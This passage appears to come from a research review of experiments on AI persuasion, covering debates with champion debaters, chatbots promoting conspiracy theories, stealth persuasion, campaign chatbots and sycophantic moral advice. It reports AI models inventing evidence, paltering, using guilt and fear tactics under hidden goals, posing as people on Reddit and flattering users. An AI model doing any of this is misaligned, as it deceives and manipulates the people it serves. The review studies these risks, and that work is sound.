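Participants in the study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Maynard expected people to stay on guard if warned that a system might mislead them. Knowing that a chatbot is arguing for one side evidently does not stop it from influencing people, although *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that they are less persuaded by one they think is politically biased.

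Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, which roughly tests whether values moved along with opinions. Among 193 people without extreme views, those whom the AI urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whom it urged to vote no. On related questions asked afterwards, the gap was 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general, 8.9 on legalising drugs of all kinds and 5.3 on synthetic drugs. On cannabis it was 2.6, which could be chance.

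The effect shrank as the questions moved away from the subject of the conversation, as one would expect if people had learned something about psychedelics. If the chatbot had made them care more about personal freedom, their views on cannabis should have changed as well. The evidence is not conclusive, because cannabis was already legal in Massachusetts and people may have had firmer views about it.

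### A contest with champion debaters

An AI might be persuasive only because nobody else spends nine minutes patiently arguing with a voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing AI systems with people who had the same opportunity to persuade. In three of their four experiments, participants exchanged typed messages with either a human or an AI, and the researchers measured their opinions on British policies.

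| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary British adults | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues and eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
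| AI | None | 13–14 points |

The debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual human was reliably better than the AI, before or after coaching. Of the listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

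Earlier research had found no such advantage. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's intentions. Their analysis covered many kinds of AI communicator, including AI newsreaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that early systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. The newer result is a better guide to what a current chatbot can do in a long typed conversation.

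### Why speed and quantity seem to matter

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, its effect on opinions was almost exactly the same as the coached debaters'.

The limit also lowered listeners' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed themselves fell by only about half as much. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come more from the information it gave than from its charm.

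The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit, or more than two a minute, and about 12 with it. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. It was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims, so listeners were apparently responding to false claims as well as true ones. They were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. Whether people thought the AI had lied had almost no relation to how much of what it wrote was false.

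This is a problem for Mercier's account of vigilance. People can check a report of an elephant in the garden against what they already believe, but they can hardly check 37 claims about housing policy that way in 15 minutes.

It is less clear why quantity persuades. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have persuaded people more per claim.

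### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

People can easily give away a pound they have just received for taking a survey, but signing a petition commits them publicly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, and that an AI's effect on attitudes did not correlate with its effect on behaviour. A chatbot that is good at changing opinions is therefore not necessarily good at changing what people do. It may be more worrying that a chatbot could change what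 people do without changing their opinions much. For example, an assistant could talk the woman with the job offer into signing the contract while hardly altering her opinion of the job.

### Moving people towards conspiracy theories

Both sides in a political dispute can usually make some true points, but an AI arguing for something false should be at a disadvantage if people can recognise weak evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people. An AI then argued for or against it.

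The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. This version raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued in favour and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the one that promoted it. On average, arguing for the truth gave the AI no advantage, but it did change more people's minds by a large amount. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

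Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. It raised belief by 4.6 points, but still lowered belief by about 11 when it argued against them. In some conversations it set out to promote the theory, started listing facts and ended up arguing against it. This seems to conflict with the British finding that invented evidence did not help. The results probably differ because a housing policy can be defended with true claims and most conspiracy theories can't.

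Even so, an AI restricted to true statements increased belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false. It chose suggestive facts and left out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The chatbot in the job-offer example does the same if it dwells on salary and says only true things, so fact-checking would not catch the problem in either case.

Newer models differed sharply when they were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. An AI's effect on people's beliefs therefore depends heavily on its developer's choices.

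After conversations in which GPT-4o promoted a theory, a second AI told participants that they had been misled and went through the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, which left people 5.8 points more sceptical than they were at the start. A correction can evidently remove false beliefs that an AI has just planted. But this correction came within minutes, from a system with access to exactly what the first one had written, whereas outside an experiment someone would first have to notice that people had been misled.

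People who came to believe a theory did not become much more willing to post about it, but those who had heard the case against it changed their posts a great deal. Reluctance to spread doubtful claims is good for public debate, but it also means that friends may never hear about the new belief or have a chance to dispute it.

Correcting a false claim is also easier than correcting a change in priorities. A second AI can show someone that a document was invented, but if a chatbot has made a person care more about success, there may be no false claim to correct.

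### Did manipulative tactics help?

The experiments so far counted any shift as persuasion, whether the AI reasoned with people or manipulated their emotions. Akbulut and colleagues separated the two in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For some participants they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency, while for others they told it not to deceive anyone.

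The model did best in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. It beat the one-sided information cards at strengthening people's preferences, reversing them, and getting people to stake part of a real bonus. On public policy, it also changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but it did not bring in significantly more donations. It did worst on health, where people chose between two food supplements. Without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

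The health result may be due as much to the cards as to the AI. The arguments on the health cards appeared as reviews by other users, which people may have trusted more than the investment analysts or search results quoted on the other cards. Participants also found the model repetitive on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious.

Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to sign up for something or to pay, even though their existing views strengthened less. The comparison between countries combined people from different conditions, so it does not show that the AI was more effective in India. Participants there may have been more willing to act regardless of what they were shown. Still, the differences show that results from the UK and the US, which supply most of the evidence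 on AI persuasion, may not hold elsewhere.

In the policy conversations, the model changed opinions about equally often whether or not it had been told to use manipulative tactics. Such tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies when it had been told to use them and 8.8% when it had not. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of belief, while attacks on an outside group and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting it.

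Bullying would therefore do little to help an AI change someone's mind, and a user who watches for pressure could miss most of the influence. A developer also cannot judge how persuasive a system is by counting the manipulative sentences it writes.

### When people held their ground

Some experiments found much less movement. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had Americans debate everyday controversies, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS, with a chatbot that took the opposite side. The analysis covered about 80 people in each of three groups. On a five-point scale, those who debated an ordinary chatbot changed their answers by 0.87 on average, which was not significantly different from the 0.75 among those who only read an opposing statement. The difference was slightly larger, but still not significant, when the chatbot had personal information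 about the participant.

The chatbot, by contrast, moved 1.2 points towards the human's position, and almost 1.5 when it had information about them. It started firmly opposed and typically finished close to neutral.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison shows only that debating added little to reading, though they conclude that people's opinions barely shifted. A difference of 0.12 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to what conversation added in the British experiments. Their groups were too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. They also measured how far people moved regardless of direction, so someone who hardened against the chatbot counted the same as someone it had persuaded.

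The experiment is more informative about the AI. Developers train chatbots to please their users, and a chatbot that gives way when people push back is a weak persuader. This offers some protection against a system that merely leans towards other values, but not against one whose operator has told it to win the argument. However, participants noticed much less of the change in the chatbot's position than the researchers measured, so a user could mistake a chatbot's giving way for independent agreement.

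*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a different limit. In that experiment, 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4, which tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views. It made people less confident, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. This may be partly because people who already feel sure have little room to become surer. Other experiments did find some strengthening. In Lin and colleagues' study, for instance, a chatbot that agreed with voters made them slightly keener on their candidate.

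If opinions are generally easier to weaken than to strengthen, that is a concern for people whose AI does not share their values, because the AI would be arguing against them. But losing confidence in an opinion is very different from changing sides. The man with the railway might still support it while feeling less sure that he was right.

### How much is left months later

For values, how long a shift lasts matters more than its size minutes after a conversation. Several of these experiments included a later round of questions.

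| Effect | Measured again after | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions, GPT-4o (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Support for a US candidate (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | About a third |
| Policy opinions, several AI models (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 14% (1.9 of 12.9 points) |
| Policy opinions, human persuaders (same study) | 5–10 months | 5%, too little to distinguish from zero |
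| Charity donations, AI and canvassers (same study) | About 4½ months | No detectable difference between them, or from no persuasion |

The longest follow-up, in September 2026, reached 2,782 people, half of them at least ten months after their conversation. An effect was still present, which makes less plausible the common objection that participants were simply telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The AI's influence also faded no faster than the humans', even though its long, rapid replies left little time to think, and opinions that people adopt without thinking them through tend not to last.

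Most of the fading seems to happen early. If a shift lost 60% of what was left every month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but about 14% did. The 60% and 14% figures come from different models and participants, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that most of a conversation's effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts. The moral leanings in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had partly faded after two weeks, which would fit this pattern.

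A lasting shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale would be hard for a person to notice, and it is no threat to their values if it happens once. These follow-ups do not show what happens when the same assistant returns to the same subject every week. The assistant might keep renewing the effect, as Barnes feared, or people might stop responding to arguments they have heard before. Hackenburg and colleagues also think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

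## Does the influence hold up in ordinary use?

Most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Participants in a persuasion experiment agree to spend several minutes discussing a policy, whereas people who open a chatbot at home mostly want help with an email, a recipe or a spreadsheet, and may go months without mentioning politics. To learn how an AI can affect its everyday users, researchers have to let them talk about whatever they like.

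### Eight weeks of quiet argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject naturally arose. Two other groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

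| Treatment | Average shift | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The effect of quiet persuasion could be zero, or as large as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the open conversation's effect. That range assumes the three groups were about equal in size, which would give a simple comparison between two of them a margin of error of about 0.09. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow the range.

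Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for opinions about a single policy. But the chatbot in the study argued against whatever each person already thought, so it pushed people in opposite directions. A company that pushed all its users the same way might also gain only one percentage point, but that could decide a close referendum.

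### What could explain a tenfold gap

A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may wait a long time. When the subject does arise, the chatbot may have room for only a sentence or two, and the user may reject or forget them. A rough formula combines these possibilities:

average shift = 0.36 × p × a × r

Here p is the share of people who ever raised the policy, a is the amount of argument they then received as a fraction of the amount in the open conversation, and r is how well that argument worked compared with the same amount in the open conversation. The formula assumes that twice as much argument has twice the effect, which is unlikely to be exactly true. To produce a shift of 0.034, the three terms must multiply to a little under 0.1, and very different combinations of values can give that product.

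| What happened over the eight weeks | p | a | r | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people raised the policy | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 |
| Everyone raised it but received little argument | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.036 |
| Everyone received plenty of argument and resisted or forgot most of it | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| Some of each | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

The open conversation moved people from the same pool on the same policy, which rules out the explanation that the policy or the participants were unusually hard to move. But all four rows of the table predict the same average, so comparing the groups' averages can't show which one is right. Chat records could show how often people raised the policy and how much argument they received. They would be a poor guide to resistance, though, because people who bring up economic policy are probably more interested in it and may hold firmer views.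 Measuring resistance would require an experiment that randomly varies how often the subject comes up.

Other evidence makes some of the rows more likely. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites polls in which between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asks. One economic policy is a much narrower subject than an election, so many of Kalla's participants may never have raised it. If open conversations lasted about nine minutes, as they did in the large British experiments, the quiet chatbot's effect corresponds to less than a minute of argument per person over eight weeks.

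Resistance looks like a weaker explanation, because the people who moved furthest were those who could see that the AI was trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly found that an AI arguing against conspiracy theories was not detectably less effective when participants were told it would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Cutting the AI's output from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation also made little difference. The effect clearly shrank only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A slanted aside in an answer about something else may contain very little of either.

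Fading can't explain the whole gap. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect that fell to about 14% of its initial size over five to ten months. Even if everyone had received a full conversation's worth of argument on the first day, and the effect had faded that much in only eight weeks, an initial effect of 0.36 would still have been about 0.05, which is more than Kalla found. Most participants therefore probably heard little argument in the first place.

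### Hidden persuasion when the subject is already on the table

A chatbot that has to hide its purpose might also argue less effectively. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants chose an ebook from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with an AI, and did not know that a fifth of the products were sponsored. Of those who used the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, which is close to chance. An AI instructed to conceal its intent was less persuasive than one without that instruction, but 40.7% of its users still chose a sponsored book.

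Hiding therefore weakened the AI's influence, but much of it remained. Everyone in this experiment had come to choose a book, so the AI never had to wait for the topic to come up. However, the choice had little consequence, as with Mercier's toothpaste buyers.

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, people who care enough about an opinion to post it invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there. Gülen (2025) reported in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* that these comments changed more minds than human comments did. The researchers stopped the experiment after an outcry over its ethics.

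The Reddit result shows that AI can persuade people who are not paid to listen and don't know they are talking to a machine. It is much weaker evidence about unwanted influence, because these people had asked for counterarguments. Users who say in such a forum that they changed their minds may also have done so only slightly or briefly.

Some of the AI's success may have come from pretending to be a person. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses an archive of the AI's comments, which the forum's moderators later released with Reddit's permission. In more than two-thirds of the comments, the AI adopted an identity or targeted the other person's, and in nearly all of them it claimed some kind of authority. It also cited outside sources more, and personal experience less, than humans did in their counterarguments. The archive can't show which of these tactics worked. An assistant that everyone knows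 is an AI could not pretend to be a person in this way.

### Where is all the persuasion?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no signs after the US midterm elections in November 2026 that AI was winning people over for the campaigns and governments that use it. Such signs would be expected if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

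Foreign propaganda campaigns that used AI also had little success. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives a similar explanation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He thinks being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

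The experiments support his point about attention more than his point about existing views. In the British experiments, people who disagreed with the AI at the start moved further than average, partly because they had more room to move. People in Kalla's open conversation also heard arguments against what they already thought. Once people are listening, a prior opinion seems to protect them only modestly from persuasion, at least on policies.

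*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. AI makes the conversation very cheap, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues put the full cost at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

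### Texts from a campaign's chatbot

A chatbot can miss most of the people it is meant to persuade because they never talk to it, as some political campaigns in 2026 show. Their chatbots text voters, answer questions using material the campaign supplies, and sometimes try to change minds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 such texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, which runs chatbots for Democratic campaigns, sent over 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations (roughly 1.2%).

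If each of Parsi's 400 conversations had been as effective as Kalla's open one, a shift of 21 percentage points, they would have changed the answers of 84 people, or about one in 270 of those the campaign texted. Votes are harder to change. Each chatbot in Lin and colleagues' American experiment shifted voting intention by perhaps one and a half points, and at that rate 400 conversations would change about six votes.

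The few who reply may become very involved. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of them stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes this figure to Parsi's campaign, but it is the firm's own estimate. Santalucia described a woman who knew she was talking to a "digital assistant". After more than half an hour, she told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never told anyone before.

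These figures measure reach, not whether the chatbots changed votes. No campaign held back a random group of voters for comparison, and people who answer a campaign's texts may already be more interested or more sympathetic than those who don't. The woman's story shows that a chatbot can gain someone's confidence within an hour, but not that the chatbot changed what she thought.

### How much the missing evidence proves

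Tadepalli's argument is convincing about propaganda and advertising, but it applies less to a chatbot that someone chooses to consult. Most of the $187 million went to images and videos, which can't respond to a viewer's doubts. Researchers and strategists found many of them too absurd to believe, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Their failure fits Mercier's account of why mass persuasion fails, but we can learn little from it about long conversations.

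Election results are also a poor way to detect small effects. If an advertisement won over one voter in a hundred, a four-point polling error would hide the change, and any voters it persuaded early would already have shown up in the polls. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

The record also leaves out influence that nobody noticed. OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to find. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms might come to light much later, and that people who were targeted have a reason to keep quiet about it. His warning is fair, but it doesn't support a belief in large hidden effects, because a lack of evidence is also what we would expect if there were no such effects.

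A more serious problem is that attention may not stay scarce. An assistant that someone consults every day already has their attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could also influence the person's allies and nearly everything the person reads, and that the person might be unable to avoid it. They would then hear one system's view from several sources and could mistake it for independent agreement. No campaign in 2026 had comparable access. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out systems that control what a platform shows its users, because the experiments don't test them.

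People may not want to leave a conversation with a chatbot, which also makes Kalla's point that chatbots can't force people to listen less reassuring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants could have stopped after two exchanges for the same pay, but they continued for seven on average. They had signed up for a study, so they were more willing than most people to talk, but the result is still some evidence that an argument with an AI doesn't drive everyone away.

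### The same subject every week

Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so we can't tell from that experiment whether repeated arguments have a cumulative effect. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and each conversation ran to ten exchanges.

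People's conviction in their initial position stayed largely stable over the four weeks, though those who trusted language models more tended to report more change. The overall stability counts against the fear that an AI could wear people down just by repeatedly raising a subject, and it fits Mercier's observation that pressure and fatigue rarely change anyone's mind.

However, the conversations made it easier than usual for participants to keep their views. They began by writing at least 50 words about their position, which may have committed them to it. For the first three exchanges, they could also choose ready-made replies that questioned the AI or told it that it was wrong. Few everyday users write out their position first and then get help defending it. Carrillo and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of how much they had changed, and in the trolley experiments most people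 underestimated how much the advice influenced them. Of the 2,545 people the researchers invited, 814 completed all four weeks, and the rest may have differed from them.

Ordinary assistants may lean towards their users' opinions more often than against them. The CITP Blog post describes a study in which 160 Americans asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms, with the memory of past conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. The slant lay mostly in what the answers emphasised. A tilt this small may have no effect on anyone, and it is more likely to entrench a person's politics than to overturn them.

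### Values come up more often than policies

Kalla tested opinions of one economic policy, which people can easily go eight weeks without discussing. But people can hardly ask for advice about work, money or family without touching on what matters to them. If Kalla's participants kept their opinions mainly because the subject seldom arose, the values of the woman with the job offer are much less protected. She raises the subject herself and discusses it for half an hour, so p and a are both close to 1.

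The outcome then depends on r, how much of the influence she takes in and keeps. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the shift in participants' priorities had nearly vanished by the next dilemma, which is encouraging. But they tested single conversations, and a chatbot that put success first in every answer about careers, holidays and birthday presents could keep renewing the shift. We can't tell from Kalla's result whether that would eventually change her values, because a chatbot promoting a single policy has few chances to renew its influence.

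Small effects on many subjects could also add up. If a chatbot changed the position of one user in a hundred on each of 50 policies, it would change one position for every two users on average. Users might notice that much slant and stop trusting the chatbot, which would reduce the total. But the total could also be larger, because someone who has changed their mind about several related policies may find the next argument more plausible.

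Kalla also did not test companionship. Participants used a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks, which is not much like having the companion that Barnes described. People may take advice from a chatbot they confide in every night but ignore the same advice from one they use for spreadsheets.

Finally, Kalla's chatbot spoke up only when the user gave it an opening. A system free to choose its moments could wait until the user was likely to listen and then start the conversation itself. If the firm that wanted to hire the woman ran her assistant, the assistant could mention the job again on the evening after she had quarrelled with her partner.

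## Do people let an AI judge right and wrong for them?

If a user asks an AI assistant to judge right and wrong for them, the assistant doesn't need to persuade them or wait for a moment when they are receptive, because they can use its verdict while keeping their own values.

A person who defers to an AI can act against their own judgement even if the AI mostly agrees with them. Suppose a man asks an assistant 50 moral questions a year and acts on every answer, and he would have reached the same verdict himself on 45 of them. On the other five, he acts against his own judgement. An AI that had to persuade him would need to overcome his resistance each time.

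### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for delegation of this kind in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as requests for computer code, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated whether each conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions, using a separate scale for each, from none to mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from a summary of the study by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

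| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of reality | Claude confirms that relatives and intelligence agencies are plotting against the user | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user asks dozens of times whether they are a good person | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life and returns for each next instruction | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

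The second row is the closest to delegated judgement. Asking once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and getting a confident verdict, was enough for a mild rating. The third row covers only actions that express a person's values. The classifier was supposed to count an ethics essay that Claude wrote for a student, but not a science essay.

About one conversation in 190 was a moderate or severe case of distorted value judgement. In a typical case, the user asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" about a partner, and Claude called the partner toxic or told the user to leave. Users almost always asked for the verdict and rarely argued with it. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to change people's moral ratings, whereas Claude was mostly answering a question.

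The figure of one in 190 is an average over everything people use Claude for, and about 40% of the conversations involved software. The rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions. These rates are also per conversation, not per person. If everyone had the same chance, a person with 500 conversations a year would have two or three of these. More probably, a few people have many and most have none, but the study did not follow users across conversations.

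### What a transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues call all this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100, signs of distorted actions in about one in 5,600, and no cases of someone adopting a value judgement that was not really their own.

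That last result is weak evidence of how often this happens. A user would be counted only if they noticed that the judgement was not theirs and told Claude so in the same conversation. A person whose values had drifted would be the least likely to do that. The researchers also found no real example to test this part of the classifier on, so they could not know whether it would detect one.

Transcripts can also make people seem more deferential than they are. Someone who asks Claude whether a partner is manipulative may also ask two friends and a sister, then decide that all of them, including Claude, are wrong. A transcript doesn't show what the person valued before the conversation or what they value a year later, so a classifier can't distinguish someone who has stopped using their own judgement from someone who was collecting opinions.

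The rates are approximate. The classifier's rating matched a human reader's in 74% of the 50 conversations checked and was within one level in 96%. The rates of 1 in 70 and 1 in 210 are one level apart.

### More of it, and users like it

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. People also discussed personal subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

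The cause is unclear. New versions of Claude came out shortly before the sharpest rise, although the increase was spread over several months. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in an AI. Who gives ratings, and why, could also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people click thumbs-down to complain about them, so personal conversations become a larger share of those rated.

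Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average on all three scales. This fits the worry raised by the ten-session example, in which a system trained on approval gains by changing its user, but these users were real and had asked for what they got. Approval was below average when people seemed to have acted on a judgement or script that was not their own. But the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. People who had adopted false beliefs kept rating the conversations highly.

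Companies usually train an AI on scores from a second model, called a preference model, rather than directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The preference model predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. Training on such a model would neither make the problem much worse nor correct it.

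### Three in four say they followed the advice

Trials make it easier to study whether people act on what an AI tells them, because researchers can ask them later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people run at the UK AI Security Institute. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

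In the hobby group, 59.5% also said yes. Many people evidently say yes to this question after any pleasant chat, perhaps because the suggestions were easy to follow or because they thought the researchers hoped for a yes. Nobody checked what they had actually done. The 16-point difference between the groups is a better measure of what was specific to personal advice, but it doesn't show that people deferred to the AI about values, since a man who wants to sleep better and takes a tip about bedtimes is pursuing his own goal.

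More troublingly, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, more than 60% of the time. An AI rated the stakes of each piece of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Maynard expected people to be on guard when they know a decision is important. The participants had also been warned to treat the advice with caution. They were least likely to follow advice about careers, but about 65% still followed it.

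Giving the model personal details about each participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase was small, but the details came only from a questionnaire.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This looks inconsistent with the trolley experiments, where ChatGPT's bare recommendation influenced people as much as a full argument. Both findings could be true if a bad reason puts people off more than no reason does, since a weak argument gives a careful reader something to reject.

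### An adviser that takes the user's side

Many users who ask an AI for a moral verdict get the one they hoped for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper describes a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Voters on the forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models replied that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

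They then tested how such answers affect people. According to Fortune (2026), 1,605 participants imagined that they had written one of these posts and read either a flattering answer or one based on what human readers had thought. Another 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering AI, then wrote a letter to the other person.

The earlier version gives results on seven-point scales. In the imagined conflicts, people who read a flattering answer rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than people who read a non-flattering one, and were 1.45 points less willing to make amends. In the real conflicts, the differences were 1.04 and 0.49 points. The results from real conflicts are the better guide to ordinary life, since people know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

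Both experiments compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter, and in the imagined conflicts the second AI told people they were wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Neither experiment had a group that consulted no AI, so we can't tell how much harm the flattery did compared with thinking the matter over alone.

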